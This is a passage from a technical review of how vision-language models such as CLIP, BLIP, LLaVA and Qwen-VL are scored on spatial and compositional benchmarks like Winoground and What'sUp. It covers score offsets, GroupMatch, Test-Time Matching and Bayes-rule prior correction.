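For a generative model, the caption offset is log P(t), the logarithm of the textual prior, because taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum. Lin and colleagues used caption probabilities from LLaVA-1.5 on Winoground and got a text score of 36.3% and an image score of 37.0%. When they divided each probability by an estimate of the caption's prior, the text score rose to 44.3%, so the offset had prevented a correct choice of caption in a fair number of items. The image score stayed at 37.0% because the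 correction for a given caption is the same for both images.

CLIP's results on What'sUp are less encouraging. Kamath and colleagues used each caption's average score with COCO photographs as an estimate of its offset, then subtracted it. Pair accuracy on Subset A rose from 0.5% to 8.7%, which fits the idea that these offsets had kept CLIP's answers nearly constant. But 8.7% is only a little above the 6.3% expected from guessing, and individual accuracy fell slightly, to 29.4%. CLIP is evidently much closer to the model without vision than to the one with perfect vision.

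### Some images also score higher regardless of the caption

On Winoground, CLIP is much worse at choosing images than at choosing captions, with an image score of 10.5% and a text score of 30.8%. Caption offsets alone would produce the opposite pattern, so the formula must also include a third part, an image offset, which is higher for some images than for others whatever the caption. This offset cancels when a model chooses between captions for one image, but not when it chooses between images.

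Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured how often this matters. For each item they computed two quantities:

m = ½ [s(t₁, i₁) + s(t₂, i₂) − s(t₂, i₁) − s(t₁, i₂)]

o = the difference, ignoring its sign, between the two images' average scores

The margin m is positive if the correct combinations score higher in total than the wrong ones. The item counts towards the image score only if m is greater than o. CLIP failed on 355 of the 400 items, and in 213 of these (60%) the margin was positive but no greater than the image offset. For the other four CLIP and SigLIP models they tested, the share was 62% to 64%. (SigLIP is a newer contrastive model.)

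They also removed the image offset without retraining. For each item, they averaged the two caption vectors and subtracted from each image vector its component along that average. They proved that this never changes which caption scores higher for an image, and that it makes the group score equal the original text score. In their run, CLIP's group score rose from 9.0% to 31.0%, and the other models gained 21 to 27 points.

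Part of that gain comes from an easier test. Random scores would also rise, from 16.7% to 25%, because the new group score requires no more than the text score did. CLIP's 31.0% is only six points above chance. The method also needs both candidate captions. When Anudeep and Poddar removed the average of two unrelated captions instead, CLIP's group score fell to 7.0%.

### GroupMatch and Test-Time Matching

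Some researchers think the group score itself is flawed. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) called Winoground's scores "relatively harsh". They identified items in which a caption fits both images, or neither very well, so the right answer is clear only when both images and both captions are seen together. A model that scores one image-caption pair at a time could score every pair in such an item accurately and still fail it.

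Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, go further and argue that the group score systematically understates what models can do. Their alternative, GroupMatch, considers every way of assigning the captions to the images one to one. It counts an item as correct if the right assignment has the highest total score. With two images and two captions, the condition is

s(t₁, i₁) + s(t₂, i₂) > s(t₂, i₁) + s(t₁, i₂)

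which is the same as a positive margin m.

Both kinds of offset cancel here because every assignment uses each caption once and each image once. In the mug example, the correct assignment totals 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and no other assignment exceeds 4. GroupMatch therefore gives full credit to the model that answers "on" to every photograph.

GroupMatch is also easier to pass by luck. There are k! ways to assign k captions to k images, so a random guess passes with probability 1/k!, compared with (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)! for the group score. The probability is 1/2 instead of 1/6 for two images, and 1/24 instead of 1/840 for four.

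If GroupMatch finds the right assignment, fine-tuning the model on that assignment until it has memorized it will make it pass the ordinary group score too. Zhu and colleagues treat the two scores as interchangeable for this reason. They also turn the idea into a training method, Test-Time Matching, which uses the test's images and captions but not its answers:

1. For each group of images and captions, find the assignment with the highest total score.
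2. Compute its lead over the second-best assignment.
3. Fine-tune the model on the assignments whose lead exceeds a threshold, as if they were known to be right.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat, usually for ten rounds.

The first round typically includes 15% to 30% of the groups, and the last includes more than 90%. Starting with a high threshold matters because the model would otherwise train on more of its early mistakes. When the researchers started low and raised the threshold, the model quickly memorized all its initial assignments, including the wrong ones, and didn't improve.

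In these Winoground results, the matching score for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, comes from the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether a caption matches an image.

| Percent of items | Group score | GroupMatch | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 50.0 | – |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 7.3 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 | 91.4 | – |

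SigLIP's rise from 10.3% to 67.0% is smaller than it looks because the two scores have different chance levels. The first score is below chance, and the second is somewhat above it. A model that knew the right assignment for a third of the items and guessed the rest would also score about 67%.

Zhu and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1's 91.4% exceeds the human score of 85.5%, but the first is a GroupMatch score and the second is a group score. The human raters' GroupMatch score can't be lower than 85.5% and is probably higher. With the simple correction for guessing just used for SigLIP, GPT-4.1 and the human raters both score about 83%. GPT-4.1 probably did about as well as the human raters, which is still far better than its group score suggests.

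### Test-Time Matching on What'sUp

What'sUp normally pairs each photograph with four captions. With only one image, no joint assignment is possible, so GroupMatch is the same as individual accuracy, and any gain has to come from the training. Test-Time Matching raised CLIP's accuracy from 30.6% to 56.8% on Subset A and from 30.9% to 49.9% on Subset B.

The researchers also split the sets into pairs of opposite relations, with two photographs and two captions each:

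| Pairs | Group score | GroupMatch | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 50.0 | – |
| Subset A, on/under | 3.9 | 78.6 | 99.0 |
| Subset A, left/right | 0.0 | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Subset B, left/right | 0.0 | 55.9 | 82.8 |
| Subset B, in front/behind | 0.0 | 47.1 | 66.7 |

The objection to the group score is right about "on" and "under". CLIP scores the right assignment higher in 78.6% of pairs, so it can distinguish the two relations to some extent, even though its group score is only 3.9%. For the other relations, GroupMatch is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the group score misses little or no ability to distinguish them.

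That makes the rise from 40.8% to 95.9% on left and right surprising. Fine-tuning must have created this ability rather than revealed one that a harsh score had hidden, because CLIP's original scores didn't contain it. The design of the test probably helped. The method assumes that one photograph in each pair shows "left" and the other "right", so the model has to find a consistent difference between them. The tripod kept nearly everything the same except the position of the object, so the model then only has to match each side with the right word. If the most confident early assignments had been mostly wrong, the same process could have taught it to swap the words everywhere.

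The procedure was also not completely unsupervised. Zhu and colleagues chose the starting threshold separately for each dataset and model, and say they sometimes went outside their usual range when this gave better results, which they could judge only with the correct answers.

### What a one-to-one assignment gives away

GroupMatch and Test-Time Matching assume that each image in a group has exactly one true caption and that no two images share it. This is true by design in Winoground and What'sUp, but it is also information about the answers. Suppose a model is tested on two photographs, one of a mug on a table and one of a mug under a table. It scores the "on" caption 1 with the right photograph and 0 with the other, but scores the "under" caption 0 with both. The right assignment adds up to 1 and the wrong one to 0, so the model passes GroupMatch by elimination, even though it can recognize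 only one of the two relations. It fails the strict score because the two captions tie for the photograph of the mug under the table.

When Zhu and colleagues removed Winoground's grouping and had SigLIP-B16 assign all the captions to all the images at once, accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 67.0% within the groups. Even this version assumes that every image has a matching caption in the collection. Someone who shows a model one photograph and asks where the mug is can't give it three others for comparison. A model that always answers "on" is useless to that person, even if it would be slightly more confident in that answer for a different photograph.

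People can also do well on the strict score without seeing the alternatives. The people tested on Winoground saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. The share who said yes served as the matching score for each pair, and these scores gave a group score of 85.5%. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do better if they saw both images and both captions together.

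Diwan and colleagues had criticized the scores, but they found that the scoring did not fully explain the models' failures. CLIP still did poorly on the 171 items that remained after they removed those with ambiguous captions, hard-to-see details or other complications. They also trained small classifiers to choose between two candidates presented together, using the internal representations of two older models, UNITER and LXMERT. With 300 items for training and 100 for testing, the classifiers did little or no better than chance. A different method might have extracted more information, but letting a model compare the candidates was not enough. What'sUp has less of the ambiguity they objected to, because its alternative captions describe positions that exclude each other, such as a mug on a table and a mug under it.

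Anudeep and Poddar's results also support the strict score. After they removed the image offset, CLIP still failed 69% of Winoground's items, and in each of these at least one image scored higher with the wrong caption. Some of these failures come from caption offsets, since the correct assignment had the higher total in 64.5% of items, about twice the share in which both images scored higher with the right caption. But random scores would reach 50% on that measure, so much of the difference may be luck. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the group score as its main measure because that score covers both directions of matching. GroupMatch is a useful addition for anyone who wants to know why a model fails, provided that each score appears beside its own chance level.

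## What models score on controlled photographs

When Kamath and colleagues published What'sUp in 2023, the 18 models they tested scored between 24.1% and 47.8% on its 820 photographs. Guessing gives 25%, and people scored 100%. In either subset, no model got all four photographs right in more than 2.9% of the sets. Some newer models score above 97%, but the experiments the researchers ran to find out why the earlier models failed are still informative.

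### The 18 models of 2023

The table shows eight of the models. XVLM learned from whole pictures and from boxes drawn around single objects, and XVLM-COCO had further training on COCO. CoCa-Caption learned to match and write captions. BLIP-VQA is BLIP after further training on VQA v2. It answered yes/no questions about each relation, while the other models in the table scored captions.

| Percent correct | Subset A | A, pairs | Subset B | B, pairs | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
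|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa-Caption | 25.5 | 1.9 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 26.5 | 1.0 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.3 | 0.5 | 31.6 | 1.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| NegCLIP | 32.5 | 5.3 | 36.3 | 2.0 | 46.9 | 46.0 |
| BLIP-2, matching head | 44.9 | 24.3 | 30.4 | 2.0 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| XVLM (16M) | 50.7 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 65.0 | 58.2 |
| XVLM-COCO | 41.7 | 17.0 | 42.4 | 15.7 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
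| BLIP-VQA | 57.8 | 44.2 | 37.7 | 21.1 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

BLIP-VQA had the highest model score on What'sUp, but its 47.8% was far below the human score, even though it nearly matched people on VQA v2. On Subset A, it got 91 of the 206 pairs right but only two of the 103 complete sets, so in 87 sets it must have gotten exactly one of the two pairs right. The most likely explanation is that it could tell "on" from "under" but not "left" from "right", although the paper doesn't break the pairs down by relation.

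On the two sets of ordinary photographs, people scored 97.3% (COCO-spatial) and 99.0% (GQA-spatial). XVLM-COCO came closest to the human scores, and the CLIP models stayed near 50%. The paper lists 50% as the text-only score for both sets but doesn't describe testing a text-only model on either, so it is unclear how much of XVLM-COCO's lead came from the photographs.

The researchers concluded that larger models weren't necessarily better. Their clearest example is CLIP, whose larger version scored 26.1% on What'sUp, while the smaller one scored 31.0%. They also compared two versions of XVLM (4M and 16M) and two of BLIP (14M and 129M), but these labels refer to the amount of training data. Rajabi and Košecká (2024), in *GSR-BENCH*, list 216 million parameters for both XVLM versions and 583 million for both BLIP versions, so these comparisons can't show how model size affects scores.

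Because XVLM scored well, the researchers suggested that training on boxes around objects helps. This is plausible, since the boxes mark where each object is, but XVLM also differs from the other models in architecture and data.

### Why the two subsets are hard to compare

Of the 18 models, 12 did better on Subset A, five did better on Subset B and one scored the same on both. BLIP-VQA scored 57.8% on Subset A and 37.7% on Subset B, and BLIP-2 scored 44.9% and 30.4%. If default relations were the main obstacle, models should do better on Subset B, because its object pairs have none.

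This doesn't show that default relations are harmless, because the subsets also differ in their relations and object sizes. A mug on a table and a mug under it appear at different heights in the picture, while a mug in front of a bowl and one behind it differ mainly in depth, which a model has to infer from cues such as overlap. "On" and "under" may be so much easier to tell apart that this outweighs any harm from the default. Zhu and colleagues' results for CLIP fit this explanation, with a GroupMatch score well above chance for on/under pairs but not for front/behind pairs. Measuring the effect of the default itself would require testing the same relations on object pairs that have a usual arrangement and pairs that don't.

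### Colors and visual analogies

A model could also fail What'sUp for simpler reasons, for example because it doesn't recognize the objects or can't handle four nearly identical captions. Kamath and colleagues checked this by editing photographs of 25 of the objects to make each one red, yellow, green or blue, with captions that differed only in color. Four CLIP-type models chose the right caption every time, but averaged 31% on relations.

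The control rules out the simple explanations, but questions about color are also easier. If the mug is the only red thing in the picture, a model can match the word "red" without working out which object it describes, whereas "on" and "under" describe how two objects are positioned relative to each other.

The researchers then looked for relations in CLIP's image vectors, using a method from research on word vectors. If the vectors represent "on" and "under" in the same way for all objects, replacing "under" with "on" should have the same effect on a bowl as on a mug. Writing I for the vector of an image,

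I(mug on table) − I(mug under table) + I(bowl under table) ≈ I(bowl on table)

For each such sum, they checked whether the right photograph was the closest to it of the four showing the bowl. Combining 25 objects with 24 others and 12 ordered pairs of relations gives 7,200 sums. The right photograph was closest in 9% of cases for relations and 61% for colors.

Choosing one of the four bowl photographs at random would be right 25% of the time. The 9% result probably means that the sum often stayed closest to the photograph it started from, the bowl under the table. So the difference between two mug photographs contained little that carried over to bowls. The test is hard to pass, though. Even for colors, where the models chose every caption correctly, the addition worked only 61% of the time, and saving a picture as a JPEG changes CLIP's vector considerably. The 9% is evidence against one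 shared direction for each relation, but a vector could still contain the relation in a less regular form.

### Training on more spatial captions

To test whether the models had seen too few spatial captions, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 300,000 examples. These mixed ordinary COCO captions with new captions for the COCO and GQA training photographs, made in the same way as those in COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial. Scores on COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial rose by 14.6 points on average, but the What'sUp score fell by 4.3 points. The table breaks down these results and adds the two experiments with LAION captions, which had little effect on the overall What'sUp score.

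| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Subset A | Subset B | COCO, one object | COCO, two objects | GQA, one object | GQA, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.3 | 31.6 | 43.7 | 51.1 | 46.5 | 47.4 |
| Spatial captions from COCO and GQA | 28.2 | 25.2 | 67.2 | 60.7 | 64.4 | 54.6 |
| LAION captions with prepositions | 31.6 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 48.9 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| The same, plus reversed copies | 32.0 | 26.5 | 39.9 | 48.9 | 47.3 | 45.7 |

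CLIP's gain, which averaged 14.6 points, depended on the kind of caption. On captions that say where one object is in the picture, such as "a dog on the left", it gained 23.5 points in COCO-spatial and 17.9 in GQA-spatial. On captions that relate two objects, the only kind in What'sUp, it gained 9.6 and 7.2. Much of the improvement was therefore in locating a single object. The published averages give both kinds equal weight, although one-object captions account for 2,247 of COCO-spatial's 2,687 images and 1,160 of GQA-spatial's 1,451.

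The drop on What'sUp was 2.1 points for Subset A and 6.4 for Subset B. One of the researchers' explanations is that the arrangements in What'sUp are unusual, but that would predict a larger drop on Subset A, where half of the photographs for a pair like mug and table defy the usual arrangement or show a rare one. The training captions may explain more of the drop, because they covered left, right, above and below but not "in front of" or "behind". CLIP had little accuracy to lose on either subset, since it had started only five to seven points above chance.

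Even after this training, CLIP remained about 33 points behind people on COCO-spatial and 40 points behind on GQA-spatial. (The paper's text gives a gap of about 50, which doesn't match its own results.) More relevant supervision improved CLIP's performance on photographs like those it had trained on, but CLIP didn't learn relations it could apply to new photographs.

### Relations in CLIP's caption vectors

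All these experiments measure how a model compares an image with a caption, so the fault could lie with its handling of either one. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, examined only the caption side. They wrote captions from the labelled relations in Visual Genome, usually five short sentences per caption, and changed one thing in each. "A cup is on a table" might become "a cup is beneath a table", or a red object might become blue. They compared CLIP's vectors for the two versions.

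The vectors hardly changed. The average cosine similarity was 0.992 after a change of relation and 0.943 after a change of color, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. For vectors of length one, the distance between them is

d = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

which gives about 0.13 for relations and 0.34 for colors. The smaller the distance, the less an image can favor one caption over the other.

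A small change can still be enough if it goes in the right direction. To test for that, Garg and Shani trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the relation or color from the vector of an unchanged caption. They then gave it the changed captions and computed

score = share of captions for which the probe names the new relation − 1 / number of relations

so that chance is zero. For comparison, they trained a second probe on nothing but the number of times each word occurs. The word counts contain the new relation word, so a caption vector that preserved the words would do at least as well.

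| CLIP (ViT-B/32), captions only | Color | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the caption vector | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Probe on word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| Caption vector as a share of word counts | 94% | 19% |
| The same share for one-sentence captions | 98% | 52% |
| Probe on the changed word's own vectors | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Highest possible score | 0.917 | 0.938 |

CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for each word, then compresses them into a single caption vector, which CLIP compares with the image. The probe identified the relation almost perfectly from the vector at the relation word, but information about the relation is lost in the compression. Replacing the caption vector with the average of all the word vectors raised the score only from 0.070 to 0.093.

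The 52% figure is more relevant to What'sUp, whose captions are single short phrases. Part of the loss in the main experiment comes from encoding five sentences as one vector. The cosine comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference between color and relation changes, because 19% of the color changes affected several sentences, while each relation change affected only one.

The vector must show which object is on which, as well as which relation word the caption contains. Garg and Shani swapped the two objects, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and trained a probe to tell original captions from swapped ones. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and some of that difference may reflect how plausible each caption sounds.

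SigLIP's caption vectors moved about twice as far as CLIP's when the relation changed, but its probe score was only 0.038, so a larger change isn't necessarily more informative. Yet SigLIP scored highest of three contrastive models on SugarCrepe's replaced relations (70.6%). A model can evidently score well above chance on such a test even when its caption vectors preserve little of the relation.

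The study helps explain why CLIP couldn't choose between captions once reversed ones were added in 2023. A model can't easily match a picture to one of two captions if it represents both in nearly the same way. But the study doesn't examine image vectors, so it doesn't show how much of CLIP's failure on What'sUp comes from captions.

### What newer models score

Rajabi and Košecká tested nine generative models in 2024. They gave each model a list of candidate captions, asked it to write out the right one, and repeated the question with the captions in different orders. An answer counted only if the model was right in every order, so a model couldn't benefit from favoring a position in the list, such as the first. On photographs with four captions, a model that guesses at random each time would almost never pass, but one that always names the same relation would still score 25%.

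| Percent correct in every order | Subset A | Subset B | COCO, two objects | GQA, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 25.0 | 31.9 | 66.6 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 58.5 | 28.2 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna), 13B | 75.0 | 20.1 | 78.6 | 84.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3), 8B | 94.2 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5, 26B | 92.2 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Yi), 34B | 82.3 | 75.7 | 87.7 | 91.1 |
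| LLaVA-NeXT (Qwen1.5), 110B | 93.9 | 54.2 | 84.1 | 94.2 |

Within a year, the best score on Subset A had risen from 57.8% to 94.2%, under a stricter rule. Subset B remained hard, mainly because of depth. InternVL got only 26.5% of the photographs with "in front of" or "behind" right, which implies about 97% on the rest of Subset B. When the prompt included estimated distances from the camera, InternVL's score on the depth relations rose to 40.7%, and the Yi model's rose from 64.7% to 81.9%. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the model with 8 billion parameters did slightly better on both subsets than the one with 110 billion.

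Finding an object and describing its relation to another turned out to be partly separate abilities. The Llama 3 model scored 94.2% on Subset A but drew an acceptable box around the smaller object in only 19.2% of cases. However, the reference boxes came from another detector, which often had low confidence about these objects.

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues published scores for seven open models on the 206 photographs in Subset A that show "on" or "under". Each model chose among four options, and these percentages are averages over all 24 option orders:

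| Model | "On" and "under" photographs |
|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 56.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.2 |
| InternVL2-1B | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (Vicuna) | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (Mistral) | 72.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.9 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's score of 61.2% depends heavily on the test procedure. The same model scored 25.0% on all of Subset A when Rajabi and Košecká required a right answer in every order, and 37.6% in the multiple-choice test that Kamath and colleagues published in 2026. The three figures come from different sets of photographs and different scoring rules, so they don't measure progress.

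On Subset B, Ma and colleagues counted a photograph as correct only if the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This test still separates small models clearly. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 6.4%, InternVL2.5-1B 39.2% and Qwen3-VL-2B 71.6%. With three options instead of four, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 92.2%.

Subset A no longer separates strong models. In the 2026 study by Kamath and colleagues, o1, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash all scored close to 98%, and the highest and lowest scores differed by only about four of the 412 photographs. None of these studies reports a score for the newest closed models, but the usual multiple-choice question leaves them hardly any room to improve.

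Researchers disagree about why weaker generative models fail. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) suggests that the image vectors entering the language model are so large that they obscure information about position, and reports better spatial reasoning after the vectors are rescaled. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to the language side, where a model can be biased toward certain relation words even when it has detected the right relation. These explanations concern a different architecture from CLIP's, so they don't contradict the evidence about caption vectors.

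### One model and two question formats

Qi and Wang (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on all 820 photographs in November 2026, in two formats. In the first, the model chose among four captions, and its score is the average over four option orders. In the second, it answered two yes/no questions per photograph, such as "is there a scarf under a table?" and "is there a scarf on a table?", and had to get both right.

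| Relation | Photographs | Choosing a caption | Two yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 410 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| On | 103 | 99.8 | 86.4 |
| Under | 103 | 100 | 84.5 |
| In front of, behind | 204 | about 91 | 98 to 100 |
| All | 820 | 97.6 | 95.6 |

The caption and yes/no totals are similar, but the errors fall on different relations. The model was weakest on "in front of" and "behind" when choosing captions, and weakest on "on" and "under" when answering yes/no questions. It answered correctly in the other format for most of the photographs it got wrong, so it had clearly detected the relation in them. Requiring the right caption in all four orders of the options lowered the caption total from 97.6% to 94.0%, so some of the correct choices depended on the order.

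The model's scores in the two formats diverged after fine-tuning. Qi and Wang trained it on 12,000 pairs of yes/no questions that it had previously got wrong, all about ordinary photographs. On a separate set of ordinary photographs, the share of spatial pairs it answered correctly rose from 66.7% to 96.8%. On What'sUp, its caption score stayed at 97.7%, and it still chose the right caption for every photograph of one object under another. But its yes/no score on those photographs fell from 84.5% to 26.4%.

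The trained model still answered yes to "under" when that was true, but for 70.3% of these photographs it also answered yes to "on". The training questions had used "above" and "below" but never "under". When the researchers asked about the same photographs with "above" and "below", the model got 99.6% of them right, so it could still identify where the object was. As in the 2023 experiment with CLIP, training on ordinary photographs raised the score on ordinary photographs and lowered it on What'sUp, but this time a second question format showed that the damage was limited to certain words.

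A near-perfect score on What'sUp also doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 91.8% of left/right pairs correctly on Qi and Wang's photographs, but only 42.9% of above/below pairs. One of the researchers labelled these photographs by hand and dropped questions he couldn't answer from the picture, so wrong labels explain little of the gap.

Even the strong closed models of 2025 differed in their scores on harder spatial questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reports 59.9% for GPT-5 and 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test where chance is 25.0%. GPT-5's scores ranged from 84.3% in one category of perspective taking to 31.6% in one category of complex logic. These questions require much more than telling "on" from "under", so a low score doesn't show which step the model got wrong.

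## Subtracting a caption's prior probability from its score

Researchers can remove the textual prior from a model's scores instead of changing the test by rewriting captions or staging photographs. Lin and colleagues found a way to do this for generative models without retraining them, and Kamath and colleagues tried a similar correction for contrastive models on What'sUp.

### The correction from Bayes' rule

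Write P_train for probabilities in a model's training data and P_test for probabilities in the test, so that P_test(t) is how often caption t is the right answer. Lin and colleagues assume that P(i | t), the probability of an image given its caption, is the same in both. By Bayes' rule, the best score for the test is then

P_test(t | i) ∝ P(i | t) × P_test(t)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out factors that are the same for every caption. A generative model doesn't supply P(i | t), but Bayes' rule for the training data gives P(i | t) ∝ P_train(t | i) / P_train(t). Substituting this,

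P_test(t | i) ∝ P_train(t | i) × P_test(t) / P_train(t)

The first factor is the model's ordinary score. The ratio after it raises a caption's score if the caption is right more often in the test than expected from its frequency in the training data.

Usually nobody knows P_test(t), but two cases are simple. If captions are as common in the test as in training, the ratio is 1 and the uncorrected score is best. If every caption is right equally often, P_test(t) is a constant, and the best score is P_train(t | i) / P_train(t). For tests in between, an exponent α from 0 to 1 sets how much of the prior to remove:

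score = P(t | i) / P(t)^α

In logarithms, this is the subtraction log P(t | i) − α log P(t). If the words alone make "on" nine times as likely as "under", α = 0.5 reduces that advantage to three to one, and α = 1 removes it.

When α = 1, the logarithm of the score is the pointwise mutual information of the caption and image, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were independent. This measure tends to overrate rare texts, and using an exponent below 1 is an established way to limit this bias.

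The assumption about P(i | t) is strong because it requires web images captioned "a mug under a table" to look like the test's photographs of that scene. What'sUp's bare scenes probably don't look much like web images. A difference in style that affects all four captions equally would cancel, but a difference in what "under" usually depicts would not.

### A worked example

Lin and colleagues give no probabilities for their picture of people posing in a kitchen, so the numbers here are invented. They are in billionths, and the last row adds a scrambled caption.

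| Caption | P(t given i) | P(t) | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people are posing in a kitchen | 10 | 2 | 7.07 | 5 |
| people are cooking in a kitchen | 12 | 3 | 6.93 | 4 |
| kitchen a in posing are people | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 6 |

Without the correction, "cooking" outscores "posing" by 12 to 10 because its prior probability is higher. The picture raised the probability of "posing" fivefold and that of "cooking" only fourfold, so full correction ranks "posing" above "cooking", but it ranks the scrambled caption first. The scrambled caption contains the same words as the true one and fits the picture about as well, so its low prior was almost all that kept its score down. Dividing by such a small prior also magnifies any error in the model's probabilities. With α = 0.5, the true caption narrowly scores highest.

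### Estimating the prior

The correction uses the model's own P(t), estimated from real photographs or noise images. Lin and colleagues compared the two on Winoground, each time using the exponent that worked best on the test. BLIP's text score was 36.0% with three noise images, 32.2% with three training images and 35.2% with a thousand training images.

Noise images did much worse when the task was to find a photograph's caption among all the captions in a large collection. On COCO, BLIP ranked a right caption first for 19.7% of photographs without correction. Full correction raised this to 24.4% when the prior came from three noise images, and to 46.2% when it came from averaging over the test's own photographs. On Flickr30k, a similar collection, correcting with noise images lowered the score from 34.6% to 27.8%, while correcting with the test's photographs raised it to 58.7%. Averaging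 over the test's photographs doesn't use the answers, but it requires access to the whole collection.

Other papers estimate P(t) differently. *MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a single black image. *Bidirectional Likelihood Estimation with Multi-Modal Large Language Models for Text-Video Retrieval* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to videos and computes P(t) by blocking the model's attention to the video. Before correction, the model had retrieved the same very probable caption for 374 of 1,003 videos.

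Whether the correction helps can depend on the input used to estimate the prior. In *BTS*, Shin (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, including objects that often accompany the ones shown. Contrasting the model's answer with its answer when the image was missing raised accuracy from 83.58% to 84.50%, but contrasting it with the answer for a noisy version of the same photograph lowered accuracy to 80.71%. A noisy photograph may still show the object, so the subtraction can remove visual evidence along with the prior. Shin also notes that a model's output without an image is only a proxy for the true average over images.

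### Results on each test

The table gives Lin and colleagues' results for BLIP, in percent. They chose the exponent in the last column using separate validation data. For COCO and Flickr30k, they estimated the prior from the test's photographs. EqBen, like Winoground, has two images and two captions per item. For ImageNet, the captions are its 1,000 labels.

| Test | Chance | Uncorrected, α = 0 | Full correction, α = 1 | Tuned α |
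|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50.0 | 89.1 | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 95.4 |
| ARO, COCO word order | 20.0 | 99.4 | 32.4 | 99.4 |
| ARO, Flickr30k word order | 20.0 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| CREPE, replaced word | 16.7 | 73.2 | 20.6 | 73.3 |
| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7 | 78.1 | 28.3 | 78.1 |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7 | 79.6 | 35.6 | 79.6 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50.0 | 92.6 | 90.4 | 94.4 |
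| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50.0 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50.0 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 92.8 |
| SugarCrepe, Replace | 50.0 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
| SugarCrepe, Swap | 50.0 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 92.4 |
| SugarCrepe, Add | 50.0 | 91.0 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| Winoground, text score | 25.0 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |
| EqBen, text score | 25.0 | 9.6 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| COCO, right caption first | near 0 | 19.7 | 46.2 | 48.0 |
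| Flickr30k, right caption first | near 0 | 34.6 | 58.7 | 63.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 18.6 | 36.2 | 40.0 |

Full correction lowers every score on ARO, CREPE, VL-CheckList and SugarCrepe, and raises every score on the other five tests. The distractors in the first four were written to be wrong and are not the right answer to any other item. In the other five, every caption or label is right for some image, so preferring one of them hurts the score as much as it helps.

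Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by how natural the distractors sound. That explains the collapse on ARO's word-order items, where the prior alone is almost enough to identify the true caption, but it doesn't fully explain the SugarCrepe results. They expected SugarCrepe's plausible distractors to make the prior unhelpful, yet full correction lowered BLIP's scores there by 5 to 10 points. BLIP's blind scores had shown that SugarCrepe's captions still contain clues, and dividing by P(t) removes the benefit of those clues too.

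The tuned exponents for the two paired tests were also close to 1, the value the derivation gives when captions are equally frequent. They averaged 0.855 for Winoground and 0.992 for EqBen.

BLIP still performs poorly after the correction, with a text score below chance on EqBen and less than nine points above chance on Winoground. BLIP's matching head, which needs no correction, scored 35.5% on Winoground and ranked a correct caption first for 71.9% of COCO photographs. The correction helped LLaVA-1.5 more, raising its text score on a smaller version of EqBen from 25.7% to 42.9% with a single noise image.

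Lin and colleagues also tested the correction on 1,000 random pairs from BLIP's own training data. BLIP ranked the right caption first for 37.1% of images without correction and 71.7% with full correction (α = 1). In a pool like this, each caption is right for one image however common its wording is on the web, so the derivation already calls for α = 1. This explains the gain more simply than their inference that BLIP favors common captions even more than its training data warrants. BLIP may well do so, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

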